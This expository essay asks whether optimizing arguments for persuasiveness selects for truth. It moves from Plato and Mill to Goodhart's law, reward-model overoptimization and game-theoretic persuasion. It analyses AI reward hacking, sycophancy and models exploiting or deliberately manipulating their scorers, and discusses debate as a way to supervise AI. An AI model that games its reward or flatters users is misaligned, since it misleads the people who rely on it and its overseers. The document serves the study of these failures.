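# Whether optimizing arguments for persuasiveness also selects for truth

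## What it would mean for persuasion to favour truth

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or decides with arguments. Lawyers, campaigners, salespeople and teachers all revise their arguments to work better on their audiences. Developers of large language models (AI systems that write text) do something similar when they train these systems partly on whether human readers approve of the answers. Some AI researchers also propose using persuasion to supervise AI. Two models would argue opposite sides of a question that is too hard for the human supervisor, who would then decide which made the better case. Both practices select arguments for how well they convince. People were asking whether this also selects for true conclusions long before AI existed.

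Persuasion favours truth if, as people get better at persuading, a larger share of the arguments that convince others have true conclusions. This has to be judged across many arguments, because rewriting a single argument that a drug works does not change whether the drug works.

Whether optimizing arguments for persuasiveness also selects for truth involves two questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. The first is whether an advocate defending the correct side convinces people more often than an equally skilled advocate defending the wrong side. The *truth advantage* is the extra persuasiveness an advocate has when defending the correct side. The second question is whether audiences end up with more or fewer correct beliefs as advocates become more persuasive. Truth could be easier to argue for at every level of skill while audiences still got worse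 at telling true from false, as happens in the worked example below.

### Measures of persuasiveness and ways to raise it

*Persuasiveness* is how often, or how far, an argument moves a judge towards the side it defends. The *judge* is the person or model that hears the arguments and decides. An experimenter can measure persuasiveness without knowing which side is right. *Judge accuracy* is the share of cases in which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Measuring it requires an *answer key* (also called ground truth), an independent record of the correct answers, which exists for school examinations but not for most political arguments.

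Researchers measure persuasiveness in three main ways. *Approval* is the share of cases in which the judge accepts an advocate's answer, or the rating the judge gives it. *Win rate* is the share of contests in which the judge prefers one advocate to a rival. *Belief shift* is the change in the judge's stated confidence from before hearing the argument to after. These measures can give different results. An advocate may shift many people's confidence by a few points without changing anyone's verdict. Win rate also depends on the opponent. An advocate who argues against an exact copy of itself, with the sides drawn at random, wins half the time however skilled it is.

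The simplest way to optimize any of these scores is *best-of-N*, generating N candidate arguments and keeping the one that a scorer rates highest. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes the model by rewarding outputs that score well, so that it produces more like them. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is RL with a reward learned from human ratings. All three apply *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a process favours the highest-scoring arguments. A larger N or a longer training run increases this pressure.

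Any score of this kind contains errors, and a model optimized for the score may learn to exploit them instead of doing the task better. This is called *reward hacking*. A familiar example is *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, since people tend to rate agreement highly.

Whether the advocate may choose a side also matters. If the side is fixed, best-of-N can only pick among arguments for the same conclusion. If the candidates argue for different conclusions, the scorer's choice of argument also determines the conclusion, and a truth advantage makes the true one more likely to be chosen.

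### One advocate or two

In a *consultancy*, a single advocate argues before a judge, and the experimenter may have assigned that advocate the wrong side. This imitates the situation of a person who can consult only one expert or AI system. In a *debate*, two advocates with opposed goals argue before the judge, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. Researchers have compared the two in experiments, mostly on questions with known answers.

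Neither protocol would help a judge much if the judge could look up or work out the answer, so experimenters put the judge at a disadvantage. With an *information gap*, the advocates have evidence the judge cannot see, such as a text only they may read, and a rival can supply a missing fact. With a *reasoning gap*, the judge sees all the evidence but reasons less well than the advocates, so a rival has to get the judge to follow a better inference from it.

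### A worked example

Suppose a consultant defends the correct answer in half of all cases and a wrong answer in the other half. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so approval averages 70%. The judge is correct when accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. Since the judge rejects only 40% of the wrong answers, judge accuracy is the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%.

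Now someone optimizes the consultant for approval, and the two acceptance rates rise to 95% and 85%. Approval rises to 90%, and accuracy is the average of 95% and 15%, which is 55%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the answer when it is right | 80% | 95% |
| Judge accepts the answer when it is wrong | 60% | 85% |
| Approval | 70% | 90% |
| Judge accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Truth advantage | 20 points | 10 points |

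Write *a* for the acceptance rate when the consultant is right and *b* for the rate when the consultant is wrong. Then

approval = (*a* + *b*) / 2

judge accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*) / 2.

Approval depends on the sum of the two rates, while accuracy depends only on their difference, which is the truth advantage. In the example, the truth advantage is positive before and after optimization, so the answer to the first part of the question is yes both times, but the advantage halves and accuracy falls with it. Optimization need not reduce accuracy. If it had raised *a* to 95% and *b* only to 65%, approval and accuracy would both have risen.

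But high approval limits how accurate the judge can be. Since *a* cannot exceed 100%, a judge who accepts 90% of the answers from a consultant who is wrong half the time must accept at least 80% of the wrong ones, and so can be correct in at most 60% of cases. That maximum was 80% at 70% approval, and it falls to 50%, no better than a coin toss, at 100% approval. With this kind of consultant, very high approval means the judge is often wrong, however good the arguments are.

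This assumes the consultant is wrong half the time. If the consultant is right in 90% of cases, the same two changes in acceptance raise judge accuracy from 76% to 87%, because deferring more to a mostly reliable adviser usually helps the judge. With these numbers, the break-even point is a consultant who is right 62.5% of the time. This matters when interpreting consultancy experiments with evenly assigned sides, since an AI system in ordinary use may be right far more than half the time. But the judge still catches only 15% of wrong answers, down from 40%, and that figure matters more than average accuracy where a single wrong answer can do great harm.

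In a debate, the judge has to choose one side, so the judge can no longer err by accepting everything. The judge's accuracy equals the win rate of the advocate on the correct side, and any increase in one advocate's win rate lowers the other's. Accuracy can still be poor. If the advocate on the wrong side wins 60% of the time, the judge is correct in 40% of cases, and further training may favour either side.

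### Older statements of the thesis

Plato makes the case against persuasion in *Gorgias*, a dialogue from about 380 BC. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, boasts that an orator would beat a physician in an election for state physician. Socrates gets him to agree that this is true only when the audience knows nothing of medicine. Socrates concludes that the orator, who is also ignorant of medicine, persuades the ignorant better than an expert can. He also separates persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces only belief. Gorgias concedes that rhetoric in the courts produces only belief, because they agree that nobody could teach so large a crowd about such important matters in so short a time.

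Socrates then classes rhetoric with cookery as a form of flattery, because it aims at pleasure without regard to what is best. He says that if a cook and a physician competed before children over which foods are good, the physician would starve. His argument concerns the judge as much as the speaker. Because children judge food by taste, learning to please them doesn't make the cook any better at feeding them, and the truth advantage is negative from the start.

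Gorgias, however, gives an example of rhetoric serving good medicine. He used to visit patients with his brother, a physician, and talk them into treatments they had refused when his brother proposed them. He concludes that rhetoric, like boxing, can do good or ill depending on who uses it, and that one should blame the man who misuses it, not his teacher.

Aristotle writes in *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, and that if judges decide wrongly, the speakers have themselves to blame. He adds that the facts do not support both sides equally well, and that what is true and better is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". This is close to the modern definition of a truth advantage, including its condition that the speakers be equally skilled, since the remark about blame implies that a clumsy speaker can lose a good case.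 Aristotle gives no evidence for this general observation, and experiments on human audiences came much later.

Aristotle also qualifies this claim, noting that even the most exact knowledge will not convince some audiences. Proof is only one of the three means of persuasion he lists. The others are the speaker's apparent character, which he thinks may be almost the most effective, and the emotions of the hearers. He says that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. A speaker can therefore become more persuasive either by making a better case or by distorting the judgment of those who assess it, and we cannot tell which happened by counting the verdicts won. As a remedy, Aristotle praises courts, such as the Areopagus in Athens, that forbid talk about anything besides the matter at issue. He expects less trouble in political assemblies, where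 the hearers are deciding about their own interests and attend more closely than jurors who decide other people's affairs.

The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from Milton's *Areopagitica*, a seventeenth-century address to the English Parliament against the licensing of books. Milton pictures Truth and Falsehood as wrestlers and asks "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" A few pages later he grants that truth often looks less plausible at first sight than many errors. The two remarks are consistent if truth's advantage comes from the contest and not from the first impression. On that reading, Milton would expect listeners to judge well after hearing the objections and replies, but badly after a single short speech. His own confidence had limits, since he would not have tolerated Catholicism.

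Two centuries later Mill defended free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859), although he thought ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He argued that people can still correct their errors through discussion and experience, so that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". He called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, because by his count the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and the authorities put it down each time. The advantage he granted truth is that people can rediscover it until one of its reappearances meets with favourable circumstances. That advantage works over centuries, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular judge who hears a particular argument will get the answer right.

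Mill argued that in morals, politics and religion the truth depends on a balance between two sets of reasons, whereas in mathematics all the argument is on one side and a student can learn a theorem from its proof without hearing anyone deny it. He thought three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in dispelling the appearances that favour a different one, so a judge who hears only one advocate cannot weigh the two sets of reasons. Mill did not think honest intentions would solve this, because people constantly suppress facts and misrepresent the other side in perfect good faith, even though he considered these the gravest offences in controversy.

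The modern vocabulary comes from a blog essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, in which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2017) calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of the people who are right. He classes violence, narrative and rhetoric as symmetric weapons because they work equally well for either side. For example, a health agency can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He assumes that, with good film-makers, both will be equally convincing whatever the facts are. In *Asymmetric Weapons*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Ravid defines the term more broadly, as any weapon inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict. That definition includes methods that favour the side that is wrong, as the cook's methods do with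 the children in Plato's example.

Alexander makes his claim only for ideal conditions, which he admits may never occur, and he says that even good debate is slow, wins partial victories and does not scale. By his minimum standards, the two parties must talk to each other, both want to be there and respect each other. They must also look for the truth together, without an audience keeping score, and stick to an agreed subject. In the debate protocol defined above, opponents answer each other on a fixed question, but they have opposed goals and a judge who awards the win. Alexander's argument therefore gives the protocol little direct support. If a contest between advocates who care only about winning favours the truth, it must do so because of its rules and the judge's abilities.

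## What happens to truth when a persuasiveness score is maximized

Even where truth has an advantage, a persuasiveness score also reflects fluency, length, flattery and agreement with what the judge already believed, so choosing arguments by this score selects for those qualities as well as for truth.

Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version predicts when a measure will fail or how badly, which depends on how hard someone selects on it and what kinds of errors it has. With some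 kinds of error, more selection always helps.

### Picking the best of sixteen

Let *T* stand for the truth of an argument, meaning the accuracy of its conclusion on a scale where the average candidate gets 0. Degrees of truth suit questions such as how much a drug helps. Suppose that the candidates argue for different conclusions and that

score = *T* + *E*,

where *E* is the error, everything that makes an argument more or less convincing than its truth warrants. Suppose also that *T* and *E* are independent and normal (they follow bell curves), with averages of zero and spreads, or standard deviations, of σ_T and σ_E. The score is then normal too, with a spread of √(σ_T² + σ_E²).

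The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × √(σ_T² + σ_E²). Part of that is luck in the error. With normal variables, the expected truth of an argument is a fixed fraction of its score, σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²), a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use. Multiplying the two expressions gives

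expected gain in truth = 1.77 × σ_T² / √(σ_T² + σ_E²).

For a thousand candidates, 3.24 replaces 1.77. The table sets the spread of truth at 1.

| Spread of error | Winner's score, best of 16 | Winner's truth, best of 16 | Winner's truth, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

The noisiest scorer produces the highest winning score, 5.58, but the least truth, because nine-tenths of that score is error. Adding candidates does little to make up for a noisy scorer. Choosing from a thousand candidates with an error spread of 3 yields less truth than choosing from sixteen with a spread of 1, since the expected maximum grows only about as fast as √(2 log *N*), where *N* is the number of candidates. If errors really were normal and independent of truth, maximizing persuasiveness would be an inefficient way to look for truth,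 but adding candidates would never lower the expected truth of the winner.

### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and if errors are distributed this way, the gain can disappear.

Suppose, as a crude example, that the scorer is perfect except that one argument in a thousand contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score, whether or not its conclusion is accurate. A search over 16 candidates seldom includes such an argument, and the winner has about 1.74 units of truth. A search over 10,000 includes about ten, and the winner is the most accurate of those ten. It has about 1.5 units of truth, while a perfect scorer would have picked an argument with 3.85. If the errors have a truly heavy tail, the same thing happens again at every larger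 scale, because a few of the trick arguments contain a much stronger trick. In the limit, the winner is the argument with the largest error. Since the error is independent of truth, that argument is no more accurate on average than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. As a score threshold rises, the average truth of the arguments above it returns to the average of the whole pool if the error's tail is heavy enough and truth's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and truth has no upper limit, the average truth of those arguments grows without bound.

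They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a model on a learned reward usually penalize it for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. When the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward by very occasionally producing extreme outputs. This hardly changes the KL divergence, and the model's answers may be no better than the original's.

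Selection can also help at first and then lose what it gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, tighter selection raises the average goal to a plateau. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, since further selection is useless but harmless. With heavy-tailed power-law errors, the average goal rises and then falls sharply back towards its unselected level. In this case, which they call the strong form, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. When the goal is truth, an argument with little truth needs a large error to pass a high threshold, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot it by a lot. So among the arguments that pass, the less accurate ones tend to have higher scores.

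El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for power-law errors suggests that even mild selection can do harm. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than about the top half of the candidates may be harmful. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in practice for two open reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and also searched directly for inputs with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't establish that human judges' errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice are probably not independent of the true value.

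The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is especially doubtful for arguments. A writer who can ignore the facts can choose whatever claims sound best, so the largest errors may be concentrated among the false conclusions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Selecting on the measure then makes the goal infinitely bad in the limit. Without independence, selection can also fail when the error has a light tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a model in which large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. Selection drives the goal to zero in this model, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

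### How average truth changes as selection tightens

Reweighting the whole pool of arguments, instead of keeping one winner, gives an exact result without assuming normality or independence. This method multiplies each argument's share of the pool by exp(*b* × score), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The number *b* sets the selection pressure: at *b* = 0 the pool is unchanged, and as *b* grows the highest scorers come to make up most of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this weighting because it is the exact solution to the usual RLHF problem of maximizing reward with a KL penalty, although real training only approximates it.

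Let argument *i* have share *p_i* in the original pool, truth *t_i* and score *s_i*. Average truth after weighting is

average truth = Σ *p_i* *t_i* exp(*b s_i*) / Σ *p_i* exp(*b s_i*).

Differentiating by *b* multiplies each term in the two sums by *s_i*. The quotient rule then gives

rate of change of average truth = average of (*t* × *s*) − (average of *t*) × (average of *s*).

The right-hand side is the covariance of truth and score, computed over the weighted pool. Average truth therefore rises while truth and score are positively correlated among the arguments now in use, and falls when they are negatively correlated. Their correlation in the original pool matters only at the start.

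Replacing *t* with *s* gives the rate at which the average score changes, which equals the variance of the score. A variance cannot be negative, so the average score keeps rising until all the remaining arguments score the same. Someone who watches only the score will see steady improvement even if the arguments are becoming less true.

In the normal model, the covariance is σ_T² for every value of *b*, so truth rises at a constant rate as *b* increases. In other pools, even very simple ones, the covariance may not stay positive.

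### A pool in which the sign flips

Suppose 40% of the arguments in a pool are true and have a persuasiveness score of 1. Another 59% are false and unpolished and score 0, and the remaining 1% are false but polished and score 3. If a true argument counts as 1 and a false one as 0, average truth is the share of arguments that are true.

| *b* | True | Plain false | Polished false | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
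| 0 | 40% | 59% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 39% | 8% | 53% | 1.99 |
| 3 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 2.80 |

At *b* = 1, for example, the weights are 0.40 × *e* = 1.09 for the true arguments, 0.59 for the plain false ones and 0.01 × *e*³ = 0.20 for the polished ones. They sum to 1.88, so the true arguments' share is 1.09 / 1.88, or 58%.

The covariance equals the true arguments' share multiplied by their score minus the mean score. True arguments always score 1, so their share grows while the mean is below 1 and shrinks once the mean passes 1, at *b* ≈ 1.13. Early on, selection mostly replaces plain false arguments with true ones. When few plain false arguments are left, it replaces true arguments with polished false ones.

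A test before optimization would give little warning. In the original pool, true arguments score 1 and false ones average 0.05, so truth appears to have a large advantage. But at *b* = 2, the false arguments in use average 2.6. A researcher who read a hundred random arguments from the original pool would have a 37% chance of seeing no polished false ones.

Strong selection favors false arguments in this pool because the most persuasive ones are all false. Heavy tails are not the cause, since no score exceeds 3. If the polished 1% were true, strong selection would favor true arguments instead. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which stronger optimization helps in this way. Answers endorsing a user's mistake all get a moderate reward, while corrections usually get none but occasionally get a very high one. Weak optimization then increases agreement with the mistake, and strong optimization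 reduces it. They also measured a tilt towards agreeing with users in real reward models.

The selection method also matters. Best-of-*N* uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether a polished argument scores 3 or 300. A polished argument wins whenever the sample contains one, and otherwise a true argument wins if there is one. With the same pool, the chance that the winner is true rises to 91% at *N* = 8 and is still 85% at *N* = 16, so a modest search does far better than exponential weighting ever does here. By *N* = 100, however, the chance has dropped to 37%, below the 40% of the unselected pool.

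### Overoptimization of learned rewards

Gao and colleagues measured this in trained language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they replaced the human rater with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used those labels to train and validate smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against a proxy, using either best-of-*N* or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

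The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers call this *overoptimization*. They plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one, and found that two formulas fitted well:

best-of-*N*: gold score = *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* (α − β log *d*).

The gold score starts at zero in both cases. The constants α and β differ between the two methods, where α controls the early gain and β controls how soon and how steeply the curve bends down. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and proxies trained on more comparisons also gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

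By the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reaching zero may take a very large number of candidates, because the KL divergence of best-of-*N* is only log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. If the score peaked at 150 candidates, it would return to zero at roughly 25 million. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point, since each step builds on the one before. But it also needs more distance to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the optimization pressure of the two methods.

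The researchers chose the best-of-*N* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

These curves show that the normal model can't fully explain the errors, because in that model the gold score never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues discuss the mismatch using four kinds of Goodhart effect distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The *regressional* kind is selection on noise, as in the best-of-16 calculation, and it makes gains smaller than the score predicts. The *extremal* kind occurs when a relation that held among ordinary answers no longer holds among unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a proxy trained without very long answers may go on rewarding length. Gao and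 colleagues think this kind explains most of the downturn. In the *causal* kind, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it, so adding more of the feature doesn't improve the answer. In the *adversarial* kind, the optimized model deliberately manipulates the scorer. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

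The experiment measured the gap between a learned scorer and the rater it imitates. A human rater can also be wrong, for example by preferring an answer that only appears to be good. Gao and colleagues name this as a separate source of overoptimization that their design leaves out. It may be the larger problem for persuasion, because even a perfect copy of the rater's judgments would score a false argument highly if it convinced the rater.

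*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train a model on preference data without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the resulting win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization.

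Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit a scorer more. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, but they compared only those two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other work in which more capable agents often obtained higher measured reward but lower true reward.

Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training and retrain the scorer on them. If *k* rounds of retraining divide the distance *d* equally and α and β stay constant, the formula for reinforcement learning implies that the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two therefore raises the score as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization and that each round helps less than the one before.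 Retraining does not help where the raters keep making the same mistake.

The most recent revision, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), addresses how much rating data a given amount of optimization requires. It models the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws and proves that with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log *M* or *K*. Increasing *K* far beyond log *M* therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Collecting more comparisons also raises the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

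The researchers tested how the results depend on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 candidates per question. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any number of candidates. The predicted curve explained 95–99% of the variation in those peaks, far more than a straight line in *M*. A curve in plain log *M* fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons contained random mistakes. As in the 2022 experiment, a model supplied the "true" preferences. The researchers also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers, and left tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

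## One advocate or two: results from economic theory

The scorers in the calculations above take every argument at face value, no matter how hard someone searched for it. But a person who knows that a salesman has chosen what to mention can allow for that. Economists study such listeners with game theory, which works out what each party will do when each anticipates the other's response. In most of these models, the listener knows what the speaker wants and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Real audiences fall short of this, but the assumption is useful because any remaining harm must come from the speaker's control over information and not from the listener's mistakes.

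### Evidence that a speaker can hide but not forge

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a sales encounter. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can hide any of the data but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check them or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, where each party responds as well as possible to the other, the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer, even though he is free to report only the good data.

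Suppose the product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the salesman can either prove the number or say nothing. If every salesman said nothing, the buyer would expect a 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it. Once they do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so a salesman with a 3 also proves it. The average quality behind silence is then 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 proves it too. Economists call this process *unravelling*. In the end, the buyer correctly treats silence as proof of the worst quality.

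Milgrom's shorter proof starts from the fact that the salesman can always disclose everything. He therefore gives a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would, so the buyer's estimate is never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so they are never too high either, because there are no underestimates to offset an overestimate. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

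So a single advocate with an obvious bias can be enough to bring out the truth. The result requires that the buyer knows which way the salesman leans, that communication costs nothing, and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. The last condition often fails. Suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and its maker has conclusive evidence about whether it works only half the time. Out of four typical drugs, one has proof that it works, one has proof that it doesn't, and two have no evidence, of which one works. The maker of the first drug publishes. The other three makers say nothing, and since one of their three drugs works, a sceptical buyer gives a silent maker's drug a one-in-three chance of working. Publishing proof that a drug doesn't work would reduce that chance to zero, so a maker with such proof stays silent, and the unravelling stops before the bad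 evidence comes out.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb, and she assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item she heard. She is not deceived on average, but she never learns how bad the rest is. To discount the salesman's report correctly, she must also know how many items he had to choose from. Similarly, a judge who hears the winner of a best-of-*N* search without being told *N* has to guess how much to discount it.

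In the laboratory, unravelling stops early. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders decide whether to disclose private information to receivers in a simple game, and asked the players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was not a mistake. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they had repeated feedback. In the five-grade example, a buyer who responds to silence by guessing 2.5 makes it worthwhile for salesmen to hide grades of 1 and 2, and so overestimates the hidden grades by one point on average. The need for repeated feedback matters outside the laboratory because patients and voters seldom get it about what an advocate left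 out.

### Claims that nobody can check

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the opposite case, in which the speaker can send any message without penalty, whatever he knows, and the listener cannot verify it. Economists call this *cheap talk*. If the speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts are, cheap talk conveys nothing. For example, if some phrase made a conviction more likely, a prosecutor would use it against every defendant, and a judge who understood this would learn nothing from hearing it.

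An adviser can credibly convey some information when his interests partly overlap with the listener's. Suppose the right dose of a drug is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The patient wants the right dose, and her adviser always wants her to take 0.1 more than that. He cannot credibly name an exact dose, because he would name one that was too high. But he can credibly say "low" or "high" if the patient takes "low" to mean below 0.3 and "high" to mean above it. She then takes the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right dose is 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he prefers to say "low" whenever the right dose is smaller and "high" whenever it is larger. He cannot credibly distinguish three or more ranges, and if he wanted her to take at least 0.25 more than the right dose, he could not credibly distinguish even two.

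Most real arguments mix evidence in Milgrom's sense, such as a quotation the judge can look up, with cheap talk, such as an expert's unsupported assurance.

### A prosecutor who chooses what to investigate

Unravelling leads a speaker to disclose the evidence he already has, but it does not oblige him to look for more. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an entirely honest speaker can gain by choosing what to find out.

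In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of error equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome truthfully. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

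The judge always acquits if she has no evidence, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if an investigation settles every case. The prosecutor's best investigation is only partly informative. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. So an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt. At that probability the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes she convicts.

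| Investigation | Convictions | Judge is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| One that settles every case | 30% | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best | 60% | 70% |

The judge is right in 70 cases, the 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions. She would have been right equally often if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everybody, but her 30 mistakes would have been acquittals of guilty people rather than convictions of innocent ones. Her accuracy is also unchanged for any other share of guilty defendants, *p*, below one half. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor yields convictions in a fraction 2*p* of cases, and the judge is correct in 1 − *p* of all cases, as she would be without him.

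The prosecutor has a large truth advantage of 57 points, because he convinces the judge in every case where the defendant is guilty and in only 43% of the cases where the defendant is innocent. Yet the judge is no more accurate overall than she would be without him, because innocent defendants are so common that her errors on them cancel her gains on the guilty. Whether a given truth advantage helps a judge thus depends on how well she would have done without the advocate.

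The example also shows that two of the measures of persuasiveness defined earlier can give different results. The conviction rate rises from zero to 60%, but the judge's average belief in guilt stays at 30%, because her belief falls to zero 40% of the time and rises to 50% the other 60%. Bayes' rule guarantees that, whatever the investigation, a rational listener can't expect its results to shift her belief in a particular direction. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches to convicting once her belief reaches 50%. He loses nothing when her belief falls from 30% to zero, because she would have acquitted anyway.

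Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor too. The judge convicts only when she believes guilt is at least 50% likely, and her beliefs must average 30% across cases, so he can win at most 60% of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior beliefs, including cheap talk and selective disclosure. A prosecutor who won more than 60% of such cases would therefore have to be exploiting some error in the judge's reasoning. A rational judge also never does worse on average by listening to the speaker, because she can always ignore him. If persuasion leaves people less accurate than they were before, that is evidence that they have misread the speaker or his evidence.

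Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the requirement to report everything with *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. They also show that letting the prosecutor conceal results doesn't change the possible outcomes, provided he can't forge them and the judge knows which investigation he ran, because a form of unravelling leads the prosecutor to disclose the results anyway. Rules against hiding evidence therefore don't solve the problem, and someone else has to be able to investigate.

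### Adding a rival

Suppose the defence can also commission any test the prosecutor could have commissioned, including further tests on the defendants he has already incriminated. A conclusive test would free 30 of those 60, so the defence orders it. More generally, whenever a report leaves guilt uncertain, one side gains by testing further. The defence gains if the chance of guilt is at least 50%, because the judge would otherwise convict, and the prosecutor gains if it is lower, because the judge would otherwise acquit. Neither side has a reason to test further only when guilt or innocence is certain. Convictions therefore fall to 30%, and the judge is always right.

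Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when competition between speakers helps a decision-maker in the older setting, where speakers hold verifiable evidence and choose what to reveal. If she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the speakers' preferences, competition may be unnecessary, as in Milgrom's sales encounter. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

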